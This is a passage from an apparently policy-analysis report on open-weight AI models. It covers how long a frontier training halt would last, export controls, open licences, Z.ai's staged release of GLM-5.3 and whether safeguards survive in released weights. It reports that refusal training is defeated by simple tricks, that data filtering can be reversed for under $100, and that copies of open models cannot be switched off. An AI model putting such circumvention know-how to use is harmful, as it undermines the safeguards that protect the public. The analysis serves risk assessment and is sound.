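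A halt would also limit how far other developers could get by copying methods. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. During a halt, other developers could still copy the leaders' existing methods, but the leaders would produce no new ones.

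Access to chips could raise or lower r. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware suggests that these rules and better defences against distillation could together widen the gap to as much as nine months. But if American companies stopped training, they would need fewer new chips, and suppliers would look for other buyers. A halt without export controls might therefore give open developers more computing power than they have now.

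Better algorithms would keep r above zero even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power in about two years. However, the estimate comes from a period when the richest companies were doing much of the research. Epoch points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and that experiments use most of a laboratory's computing power. If those companies stopped their research, algorithms would probably improve more slowly, unless open models became good enough at AI research to do much of it.

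### What a halt leaves running

People who had downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it and could get more out of it without training a new model from scratch. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress in AI now comes after a model's release. Companies fine-tune the model, train it further by trial and error, or use more computing time on each question.

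Distilling one public model into another takes especially little compute. Developers have transferred R1's reasoning to smaller models by training them on about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Training normally takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 32 billion weights this way takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require approval only above 10²² operations, more than ten times as many.

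Developers can shrink a model only so far this way. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Even so, Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A halt would probably slow this too, since developers train many small models with far more computing power than the R1 example required. But home users would keep getting better models for a while after frontier models stopped improving.

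Using more computing time to run a model has a similar effect. A user can let the model work for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. This helps most when the answer is easy to check, such as whether a program works. It may not make up for every missing skill. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

Programmers could also improve the software that lets a model search files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their tests than Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus was more useful in practice because Anthropic had built better software for it. Anyone can build such software for K3 without Moonshot's permission, and a limit on training operations would not cover it.

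These improvements matter for misuse. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. A halt would not prevent these attacks, because the model and the method are already available.

### Where governments could enforce it

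In June 2026, an American export order made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order could work because both were hosted services. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that it required a licence for any foreign user, and that Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time. Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

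Chips are the strongest of these, because nobody can copy them. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, performs about 10²² operations a week. Secretly training a model like K2.5 on that cluster would therefore take about eleven years. This protection weakens as training methods improve. If the required operations fell by two-thirds a year, a run started two years later would take about fifteen months.

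Developers can get around chip controls by renting computing power. A Chinese developer need not import a chip if it can use one in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, so officials must monitor data centres and their customers as well as shipments. Developers can also turn to other suppliers, as DeepSeek is doing by adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

American chip controls may even have encouraged open release. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how open-weight models quickly became central to Chinese developers' response to the chip restrictions of October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT a month later. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that a shortage of chips is one reason. A company with few chips struggles to serve its customers while also training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, other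 companies can supply the hardware to run the model.

A government could also require the companies that host these models to drop a model, filter requests or check their customers. Such rules would reach a large share of ordinary use. One host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The rules would not reach anyone with enough hardware to run the models themselves. Few people could do that with the biggest models, since Webster notes that running them at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Smaller models need less hardware, so the rules would be easy to avoid.

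Closed companies can also make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and such measures are reportedly affecting DeepSeek. But blocking most of the traffic may not be enough. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, according to Epoch. If Anthropic had blocked 96 per cent of them, MiniMax would still have had 4 billion, as many as developers needed to distil R1. R1 showed its reasoning in full, however, and a student model learns less from answers alone.

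Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that enforcement will make distillation slower and more expensive but will not end it, especially when a state backs it. Sequoia invests in technology companies and so has a stake in how governments treat them. In its view, every Western advance gives Chinese laboratories another teacher. If that is right, a halt would stop the supply of new teachers, which enforcement cannot do.

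None of these measures can recall a published model. At best, export controls limit how many people run it at scale and how quickly somebody can train its successor. A government that wants to stop a model from spreading has to act before the developer publishes the weights. For most of the strongest open models in 2026, only the Chinese government could have done that.

### China's position

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3. He also asked them to "ensure security and controllability" and to guard against loss of control. Webster thinks it is a mistake to quote only the call for openness. Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security, and he believes they have not decided how to balance the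 two for open models. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed.

Webster is confident that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk, and the releases had clear advantages for China. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, brought attention and investment to Chinese startups, and undercut the expensive services of the American companies that benefit from chip controls.

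Webster doubted some observers' prediction that the Communist Party would turn against open models because dissidents could use them. People in China must verify their identity to use the large online platforms, so the state can trace anyone who tries to organise on them, with or without AI. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible reason for a crackdown. When he wrote in August, American and British testers had found the leading Chinese models well behind the frontier in attacking computer systems.

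GLM-5.3 changed that within weeks. By autumn Beijing had proposed its export limits on AI hacking tools. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights, although Alibaba may have had commercial reasons. Chinese policy has moved towards control without ending open release. Moonshot, for example, still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

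A halt would require China to restrict training. If it banned only publication, its companies could keep training models, and other countries would find it harder to tell how advanced those models were because they could no longer download and test them. Beijing has some reason to agree to restrict training because it fears losing control of AI, but it also wants to catch up with the United States, and would be especially reluctant if it suspected that American companies were continuing in secret.

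Even an agreement between the United States and China would need to cover open developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, which released the weights of its Large 4 model at about the same time as K3.1 Pro. But few companies, open or closed, can train near the frontier. Open weights make a halt by closed companies alone very short. They are a smaller obstacle to a halt on all large training runs, because someone who has downloaded a model still lacks the chips to build a much better one.

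### Whether openness speeds up the frontier or slows it down

Open developers have so far chased the frontier, but they may also affect how fast it moves. When a developer publishes a model and explains how it works, richer companies can use the same methods on more chips. DeepSeek, for example, has published a technique that reduces the memory a model needs and another that makes training by trial and error cheaper. Epoch notes that ideas flow in both directions and that large laboratories still follow the academic literature.

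Competition may add to this. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, describes a pattern in which closed models pull ahead, open ones catch up and "the whole market moves faster". Releases have become more frequent, which fits his description. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the current cycle, compared with 120 days in the previous one and 213 before that. But the two companies are also racing each other, so nobody can say how much of the speed-up is due to open models.

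Open weights can also have the opposite effect, by reducing closed companies' revenue. These companies pay for chips and research partly with income from their models, and customers have been moving to cheaper ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of the software company Kong as saying that the use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Business Standard (2026) reports that in June the five models that processed the most text on OpenRouter all had open weights. If this continued, closed companies might no longer be able to afford ever larger training runs.

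By mid-2026 the loss of customers had not yet had that effect. Mozilla estimated in July that open models handled about a third of real-world AI use but earned only 4 per cent of the revenue. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast. Open models had mostly taken over routine work that brings in little money, while customers with difficult work kept paying for the best models. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 may score higher on their tests. Openness would be a much stronger brake if open models took over the difficult work too.

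### Gold's proposal to publish every public model

On 12 September, a few hours after Amodei called for pacing, the software engineer Jake Gold proposed forcing it through a law requiring open weights for any model that a company offers to the public (*An open letter to Dario*, Gold 2026). Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on the day it launched the service. Models used only internally would be exempt. Gold believes that large companies end up writing every other kind of AI regulation to suit themselves, and that his rule has "nothing in it to game or dodge". He builds AI infrastructure for a living, so he might gain from free access to the best models.

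Gold does not explain how his law would slow the frontier, but the obvious mechanism is lost revenue. Once other hosts could sell Fable, Anthropic would have to compete with them on price and could no longer recover the cost of training. As a rough guide, Mozilla's figures give open models a third of use but 4 per cent of revenue, which means they earn about a twelfth as much per unit of use as closed models. If all AI use earned that lower rate, the industry's revenue would fall to about 12 per cent of its present level.

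The real fall would probably be smaller. Customers use closed models for harder tasks and would still pay for good software, support and security, and lower prices would attract more use. But even a fall of half would hurt a company that depends on selling access. Tunguz reported in 2026 that Anthropic was about to make its first quarterly profit, and Epoch says research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. Investors have been covering the losses because they expect large profits later. Gold's law would greatly weaken that expectation, so it could reduce spending on new models well before the money ran out.

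It would slow companies like Google less, because they have other income. They could keep training models to improve their own products or to stay ahead of a competitor. Governments could also pay for training, and Gold would allow them access to unreleased models.

The law would be easier to dodge than Gold thinks. Anthropic already sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has verified. Under Gold's rule, it could stop offering Fable to the public, sell Mythos to a longer list of approved customers and publish nothing. If the law counted those sales as public, Anthropic could still keep its best model for its own researchers. Fewer people would then have access to the most powerful AI, and a company using it to develop its successor could advance faster than outsiders could track.

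Gold's law would also undermine any later halt. It would reduce g to almost nothing each time a closed company launched a model, so open developers would start from the frontier instead of several months behind it. They would no longer need to distil the model, since they would have the weights. If the closed companies then stopped, their only lead would be their unreleased models. Each public model's weights would also be released with whatever ability the model had to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, without the months that defenders now get to prepare. The proposal might slow spending at the frontier, but it would do so by giving up the time a halt is supposed to provide.

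### What would settle the question

The most useful missing number is how fast open developers improve when they have nobody ahead to copy. Researchers could estimate it from the tasks on which open models already lead, such as building web pages. If open models' scores on those tasks keep rising as fast as on others, open developers depend little on the frontier and would soon pass closed companies that halted. If progress slows whenever open models take the lead, a halt by closed companies would last longer than t = g / r implies. Researchers would need private tests, because developers can raise their scores on public ones without making the model better at anything else.

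Another test began in autumn 2026, when the United States tightened access to rented chips and, at about the same time, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. If the next two generations of Chinese models fall further behind on private benchmarks, at least one of these measures works. To tell which, researchers could compare developers that lost access to rented chips with those, such as DeepSeek, that are moving to Chinese chips.

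Anthropic's decision to postpone training by at least six weeks will reveal much less. Epoch's estimates of the lag differ by two months depending on how strictly it defines catching up, so a six-week change could easily go unnoticed. Outsiders also need to know how capable the closed companies' unreleased models are. The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman have promised could report how far ahead these models are without revealing how they work.

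Gold's claim that open release slows frontier AI development depends on how closed companies respond when a strong open model takes some of their best-paying customers. He is right about the direction of the effect if they cut their training plans, and wrong if they borrow more and train faster. By the end of 2026, open models had not taken enough of that business to show which would happen.

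## Licences and release rules that allow for catastrophic risk

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer worried about catastrophe has to act before release. It can write conditions into the licence, limit who receives the weights, or delay release. Open-source principles allow a developer to delay as long as it likes, but they forbid restrictions on who may use a model and for what. Such restrictions would do little to stop a determined attacker.

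### Why open source allows dangerous uses

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, uses ten criteria, known as the Open Source Definition, to decide which software licences count as open source. The fifth forbids discrimination against any person or group. The sixth forbids a licence to exclude any field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. A licence that let people use a model for everything except designing viruses would therefore not count as open source.

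Bruce Perens, the main author of the Open Source Definition, knew that people would often have good reasons for restricting how a program is used. He described a circuit-design program from Berkeley whose licence barred the South African police from using it. Many people sympathised with the ban under apartheid, but it stayed in the licence after apartheid ended. Perens thought that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group should both be able to use the same program, and that their dispute belonged in Congress. The rule against such restrictions is also practical, because a modern program may contain hundreds of components by different authors. If each author added a list of forbidden uses, a company would have to check every list before using the program.

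Under the Open Source Definition, a licence cannot forbid criminal uses of software, but those uses remain illegal. A burglar who plans his route with free mapping software can still be prosecuted. Relying on the police is reasonable for burglary, but punishment comes too late if a single crime could kill millions of people.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A system either meets this definition or does not, though Tse and colleagues say it treats openness as a spectrum. The Linux Foundation's framework does treat openness that way, by grading releases. The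 Open Source Initiative's definition has no exception for dangerous models, so a release does not qualify if the developer vets applicants or bans even one use.

### What a responsible-use licence can do

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) deliberately break this rule. The developer gives the model away but lists forbidden uses, and anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. BigScience wrote such a licence for BLOOM in 2022, and the image model Stable Diffusion was released under a similar one that year. Both forbid using the model to break the law, exploit children or give medical advice. Meta's terms for its Llama models also ban many uses, including military ones. Its terms for Llama 4 restrict who may use the models as well, granting no rights to individuals or companies based in the European Union.

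To enforce these licences, a developer has to discover a breach, find the person responsible and sue. If the model runs on a private computer, the developer will probably never discover the breach, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone planning mass murder. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the copy back.

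The legal basis of these licences is also uncertain. A computer calculates a model's weights, so courts may decide that copyright does not protect them. The licence would then be only a contract, and someone who got the files secondhand might never have agreed to it. Even users who mean no harm lose track of the terms. Tse and colleagues note that modified models that people upload do not reliably keep the original's restrictions.

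The people most likely to obey a responsible-use licence are those who pose the least danger. A clinic's lawyers will notice the ban on medical advice and tell it not to use the model, but a terrorist will ignore the licence. The developer may also lose users to less restrictive competitors. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that 81 per cent of Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights carry MIT or Apache 2.0, standard licences that permit almost anything, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

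A licence has more effect on companies that host models, because they are easy to find and have money to lose. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 targets the largest of these companies. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its earlier models under the MIT licence but wrote its own for GLM-5.3. A company that sells access to models and has more than 10 billion dollars in revenue over any twelve consecutive months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Everyone else can treat the licence as if it were MIT. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis on an IT company's website, observes that the review requirement alone disqualifies the licence as open source, because it makes a use depend on Z.ai's approval.

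As a defence against catastrophe, the condition applies to the wrong companies. A cloud provider of that size has its own security staff and can already monitor its customers, whereas a small host needs no review even if it does not check its customers at all. The condition may do more to give Z.ai bargaining power over large competitors, much as K3's licence does for Moonshot. Z.ai also published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence, and Anthropic's researchers later used that model to build a working browser attack.

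### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

If a licence cannot keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues published a framework for this decision in November 2026. Five of them work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and three for Z.ai, whose own releases the framework would govern. They started from an earlier framework for all frontier models, which assumed that a developer could check its customers, filter their requests and withdraw a model, and worked out what a developer could still do without those controls. Their six-stage framework covers only open models near the frontier in some dangerous field.

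The developer first identifies what could go wrong. Tse and colleagues cover accidents as well as deliberate misuse. A company can weaken a model's refusals without noticing by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and a flaw in one popular model can spread to thousands of products built on it. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of human control because evidence is lacking that publishing weights makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

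That is a fair summary of the evidence, but a strong argument on the other side is that a developer can switch off a hosted model that acts against the developer's wishes, while no one could switch off every copy of an open one. The framework covers this danger indirectly, because it borrows a list of unacceptable outcomes, or "red lines", that includes loss of control. A model that crossed that line should stay unpublished. But Tse and colleagues explain only how open release changes the risk of misuse and accidents, not how it changes the risk of loss of control.

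Next, the developer sets thresholds, which means deciding how much risk is too much. Tse and colleagues ask it to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people run the model. A company that sells access has some control over this, but one that publishes weights could find its model in a bank, a hospital or a criminal's basement.
- **Threat source** is who or what might cause the harm. Few people can retrain a large model, but a skilled team can strip out its safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.
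- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do. For open weights, the developer should judge this by what a well-funded team could get out of the model with further training.
- **Societal resilience** is how well people can withstand the harm, for instance because DNA suppliers check their orders. Open release can help here by giving defenders the model too.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. An open model crosses it sooner than a hosted model with the same abilities, because it lacks the hosted model's filters and account checks.

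Tse and colleagues offer no formula for combining the dimensions and instead recommend a "holistic judgment", which makes it easier for a developer that wants to publish to persuade itself that it should. Resilience is especially hard to judge because it varies between countries, while published weights are available in all of them. A country with good software defences might cope with a model that would cripple hospitals in a neighbouring country. In a pandemic, the least prepared country could endanger all the others.

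In the third stage, the developer measures the risk. It should retrain its own model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS, and give outside auditors full access to the weights. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with those people can already use. A model more capable than the best closed ones needs the most intensive evaluation and an independent audit, while one far behind them needs only light checks. The developer should test again whenever it materially changes the training data, the model's tools or the release plan.

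The fourth stage uses the results to place the model in one of three zones. A model is green if its risk would be broadly acceptable even after someone altered it maliciously, and the developer may then publish the weights with proper documentation. A yellow model carries risks that are tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can release it in stages, give it to vetted researchers, or host it while considering whether to publish. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, it is too late to suspend the release, and everyone else has to strengthen their defences.

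The last two stages concern safeguards and responsibility. Most safeguards have to be in place before publication, and whether any built into the weights can last is a separate technical question. Tse and colleagues want developers to set up internal review, and they consider sites such as Hugging Face the natural place to check who downloads a model. They leave open who is responsible when somebody alters a model and causes harm with it. The framework is voluntary, and each developer decides which zone its model belongs in.

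### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company explains that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Z.ai measured a score of 54.4 per cent, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting them grew beyond what the company had intended.

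During the delay, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and ordinary customers could already use it through subscriptions starting at 18 dollars a month. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the release of the full weights to 28 August, while noze dates it to 25 August. By 2 September, Hugging Face had recorded 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of Flash, according to noze.

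Z.ai deserves some credit for this. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified a delay publicly on safety grounds. Wagner is not a detached observer, since Tse and colleagues thank him for his comments on their framework, but nobody seems to have offered an earlier example. The company also used its models to help defenders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a public list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, and Z.ai offered to scan other projects for their maintainers.

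It is much less clear that the delay made the published model safer. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only the copies that Z.ai or a cooperative host runs. Only the refusal training was released with the weights, and Fasano and colleagues later found that simple tricks usually defeated it. Reserving functions for verified users also made little sense once everyone had the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model.

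A stage works as a safety check only if a bad result can prevent the next stage, but Z.ai announced an approximate release date before its partners had finished testing. The model card gives no results from the safety evaluation, and KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only once the evaluations were complete, but the only source they cite for this is Z.ai's own post of 14 August, two weeks before the release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights became public.

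Tse and colleagues do not say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in. They argue that an open model's remaining risk depends largely on how well its safety training lasts. GLM-5.3's safeguards were so weak that it is hard to see how it could have been green. It might have been yellow, in which case Z.ai could have continued with vetted access. OpenAI and Anthropic do this for their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use, and neither has set a date for publishing the weights.

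Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge weights by what a team with comparable resources could get out of them through such training. By that standard, an assessor of GLM-5.2 in June should have credited it with close to the hacking ability that GLM-5.3 showed in August. Z.ai knew the model better than anyone and did not foresee that ability. If developers cannot predict what further training will produce, they need a wide margin of safety, and the framework does not specify how wide.

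### Two other ways to decide

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that developers should publish an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, reversing the position that Ben Brooks and most libertarians defend. The think tank wants government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long. Developers could present their evidence in a safety case, a format that Britain's AI Security Institute has developed. The developer states precisely what it claims about a model, presents the evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim.

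Under voluntary frameworks, one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. Common standards would address this weakness. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The example is only suggestive, since general benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, but nobody had required DeepSeek to measure this.

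The Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, wants more open releases and proposes making them a condition of antitrust relief. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal exemption that would let them cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation without being accused of forming a cartel. It would not protect them from liability for damage their models caused. Under the institute's proposal, any company that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

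The release schedule matters because businesses are reluctant to build on a model that may have no successor. American companies now publish open models irregularly, which the Manhattan Institute considers a main reason developers choose Chinese ones. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of open-weight model downloads on Hugging Face, and American models made up 36.5 per cent. If the antitrust exemption also covered agreements to slow down, it would remove the antitrust problem with Amodei's plan for pacing.

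The Manhattan Institute admits that it is hard to find models good enough to beat the Chinese competition, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the company's most valuable secrets. GLM-5.3 makes this harder. Its coding and hacking improved in the same course of training, so an American model that beat it at coding might well be at least as good at breaking into computers. An evaluator who compared the American model with existing ones could still approve it, because GLM-5.3 is already public, but one who used an earlier baseline might have to refuse. The trade therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which both sides would want to settle before Congress passed anything.

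A company under commercial pressure might also meet the schedule by releasing weak models. These would still help hospitals and small businesses, but they would not win back many developers from China. Evaluators would be under pressure to approve a dangerous model if they knew that refusing would make the company miss a legal deadline. A sensible version of the trade would excuse a company from the deadline if its model had failed the test.

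### When waiting pays

Both staged release and a fixed delay postpone benefits to prevent harm. Waiting is worthwhile if the benefit lost per month, multiplied by the number of months, is less than the expected harm that the delay prevents.

The table describes a hypothetical model that is good at finding software flaws. Publishing it would bring benefits worth $40 million a month, but if the developer published it today, attackers would do an expected $300 million of damage. If the developer first gives the model to people who maintain important software, they repair enough flaws each month to halve the remaining expected damage. All the figures in the table follow from these assumptions, and none is an estimate for a real model.

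| Months of waiting | Benefit lost | Harm prevented | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $150 million | $110 million |
| 2 | $80 million | $225 million | $145 million |
| 3 | $120 million | $263 million | $143 million |
| 6 | $240 million | $295 million | $55 million |
| 8 | $320 million | $299 million | –$21 million |

The rule alone would permit a needlessly long delay, because any wait of up to seven months is better than publishing at once. It works better if the developer applies it to one month at a time. The second month of waiting prevents $75 million of harm and costs $40 million, so it is worthwhile. The third prevents slightly less harm than it costs, so the best wait is two months. A two-week delay, like Z.ai's, would capture less than half of the possible gain.

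A developer can reduce the cost of waiting by selling access in the meantime, as Z.ai did. If half the benefit reached people through the hosted model, each month of waiting would cost only $20 million and the best wait would rise to three months. People who need the weights themselves, such as interpretability researchers and hospitals that cannot send data outside, would still lose out.

Delaying a release prevents little harm if another developer publishes an equally capable model one month into the delay, because attackers can use that model instead. The developer that waits still loses the benefits of releasing earlier. Chinese companies published three increasingly capable hacking models within about three months in 2026, so no single company could count on a long head start. Waiting would achieve more if open developers agreed on a common delay, though in the United States such an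 agreement might need the same antitrust exemption as pacing.

The rule can also mislead, because it assumes that the developer should publish at some point. Suppose a different model would bring the same $40 million a month but could help someone start a pandemic, with an expected harm of $2 billion. Better vaccines and DNA checks would reduce that harm by only $20 million for each month of waiting. Each month's delay would lose more in benefit than it saved in harm, so under the rule the developer should not wait. But if the model would be useful for 18 months before something better replaced it, its total benefit would be $720 million, far below the expected harm, and the developer should not publish it at all. The developer has to compare the total benefit with the total harm before considering when to publish.

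### Which freedoms survive

The table shows how far each scheme preserves the four freedoms in the Open Source AI Definition. No scheme requires developers to publish their training data or code, so even the most permissive would leave people less able to study a model than the definition requires.

| Scheme | Use | Study and modify | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-use licence | Anything except the listed uses | Anyone | Anyone, with the same restrictions |
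| GLM-5.3's licence | Anything, but the largest hosts need Z.ai's approval | Anyone | Anyone, with the same condition |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Approved users, under the developer's rules | Only as far as the developer permits | Nobody |
| Gated download | Approved applicants, for agreed purposes | Approved applicants | Usually nobody |
| Scheduled release under the safe harbour | Depends on the licence | Anyone, for models that pass the test | Depends on the licence |
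| Delayed publication under an MIT licence | Anyone, after the wait | Anyone, after the wait | Anyone, after the wait |

Tse and colleagues argue that staged release, access for vetted researchers and controlled downloads preserve many of the benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny. Some benefits do survive, since the defenders Anthropic approved for Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws without anyone publishing the weights, and an approved laboratory can examine a model as thoroughly as it could examine an open one.

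Supporters of open source can reply that this is no longer openness, because the point of the four freedoms is that nobody has to ask permission. A company that approves applicants will tend to choose well-known institutions, and it can turn away its critics. It is unlikely to have heard of the broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, which may have nobody with time to apply. Approved users cannot pass the model on, so they cannot build the thousands of variants that make open models useful to people the developer never thought of. The company can also close the programme at any time.

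Gated access is not open release, and developers should stop calling it open, but that does not make it wrong. A laboratory that studies smallpox also refuses most applicants, and few people think it should send samples to anyone who asks. Gated access is a reasonable way to handle a model too dangerous to publish, but it should not become the normal way to release something like a speech model for a language with few speakers.

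Open-source supporters have the least reason to oppose delayed release, because the Open Source Definition governs the terms on which people receive a program and sets no deadline for releasing it. Delay suits a model that is good at hacking, since the developer can wait six months while defenders fix what they can, then release the model for anyone to use for any purpose. No licence or schedule would make a model that could help someone start a pandemic both open and safe, so its developer would have to keep the weights private or accept the danger.

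## Whether safeguards can survive inside released weights

A large part of the dispute over open release depends on tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard inside the weights survives further training or editing by someone else. If safeguards could stop anyone from using a published copy of a powerful model for catastrophic ends, developers could release the model as supporters of open release want, and people who worry about engineered pandemics would have much less to object to.

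The usual safeguards do little to resist tampering once weights are released, since users can switch off filters and train away refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research suggesting that this is because fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. A model that refuses questions about viruses still contains what it learned about them.

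To build safeguards deeper into models, researchers have tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training models to resist later changes, and confining the material to a part of the model that the developer can delete before release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit EleutherAI or Britain's AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text for one model unfiltered. For the others, a program searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged any that contained at least two. The researchers removed the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total, from the main stage of training. In one version, they used a small language model to pick out harmless scientific documents from those flagged and keep them for the final stage.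 Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

They then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless but related to weapons. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they removed questions that a model could guess from the options alone. In a harder format, where a model has to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

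O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the missing knowledge could be restored by retraining the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times longer than models whose safeguards were added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly broke the safeguards added later. Resistance to ordinary retraining is useful because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm.

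However, the protection can be cheap to remove. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attack was not large in absolute terms, but hope that the text, rather than computing power, will be the obstacle. The makers of the biology test spent over $200,000 on their questions and training texts. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute, though an attacker with expert help would need to collect it only once.

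Maiwald and colleagues examined a case where the data are easy to get. They studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have removed viral proteins from the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the largest model clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. Retraining on the missing families restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing time. The sequences came from a public database, so the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hope for would not exist here.

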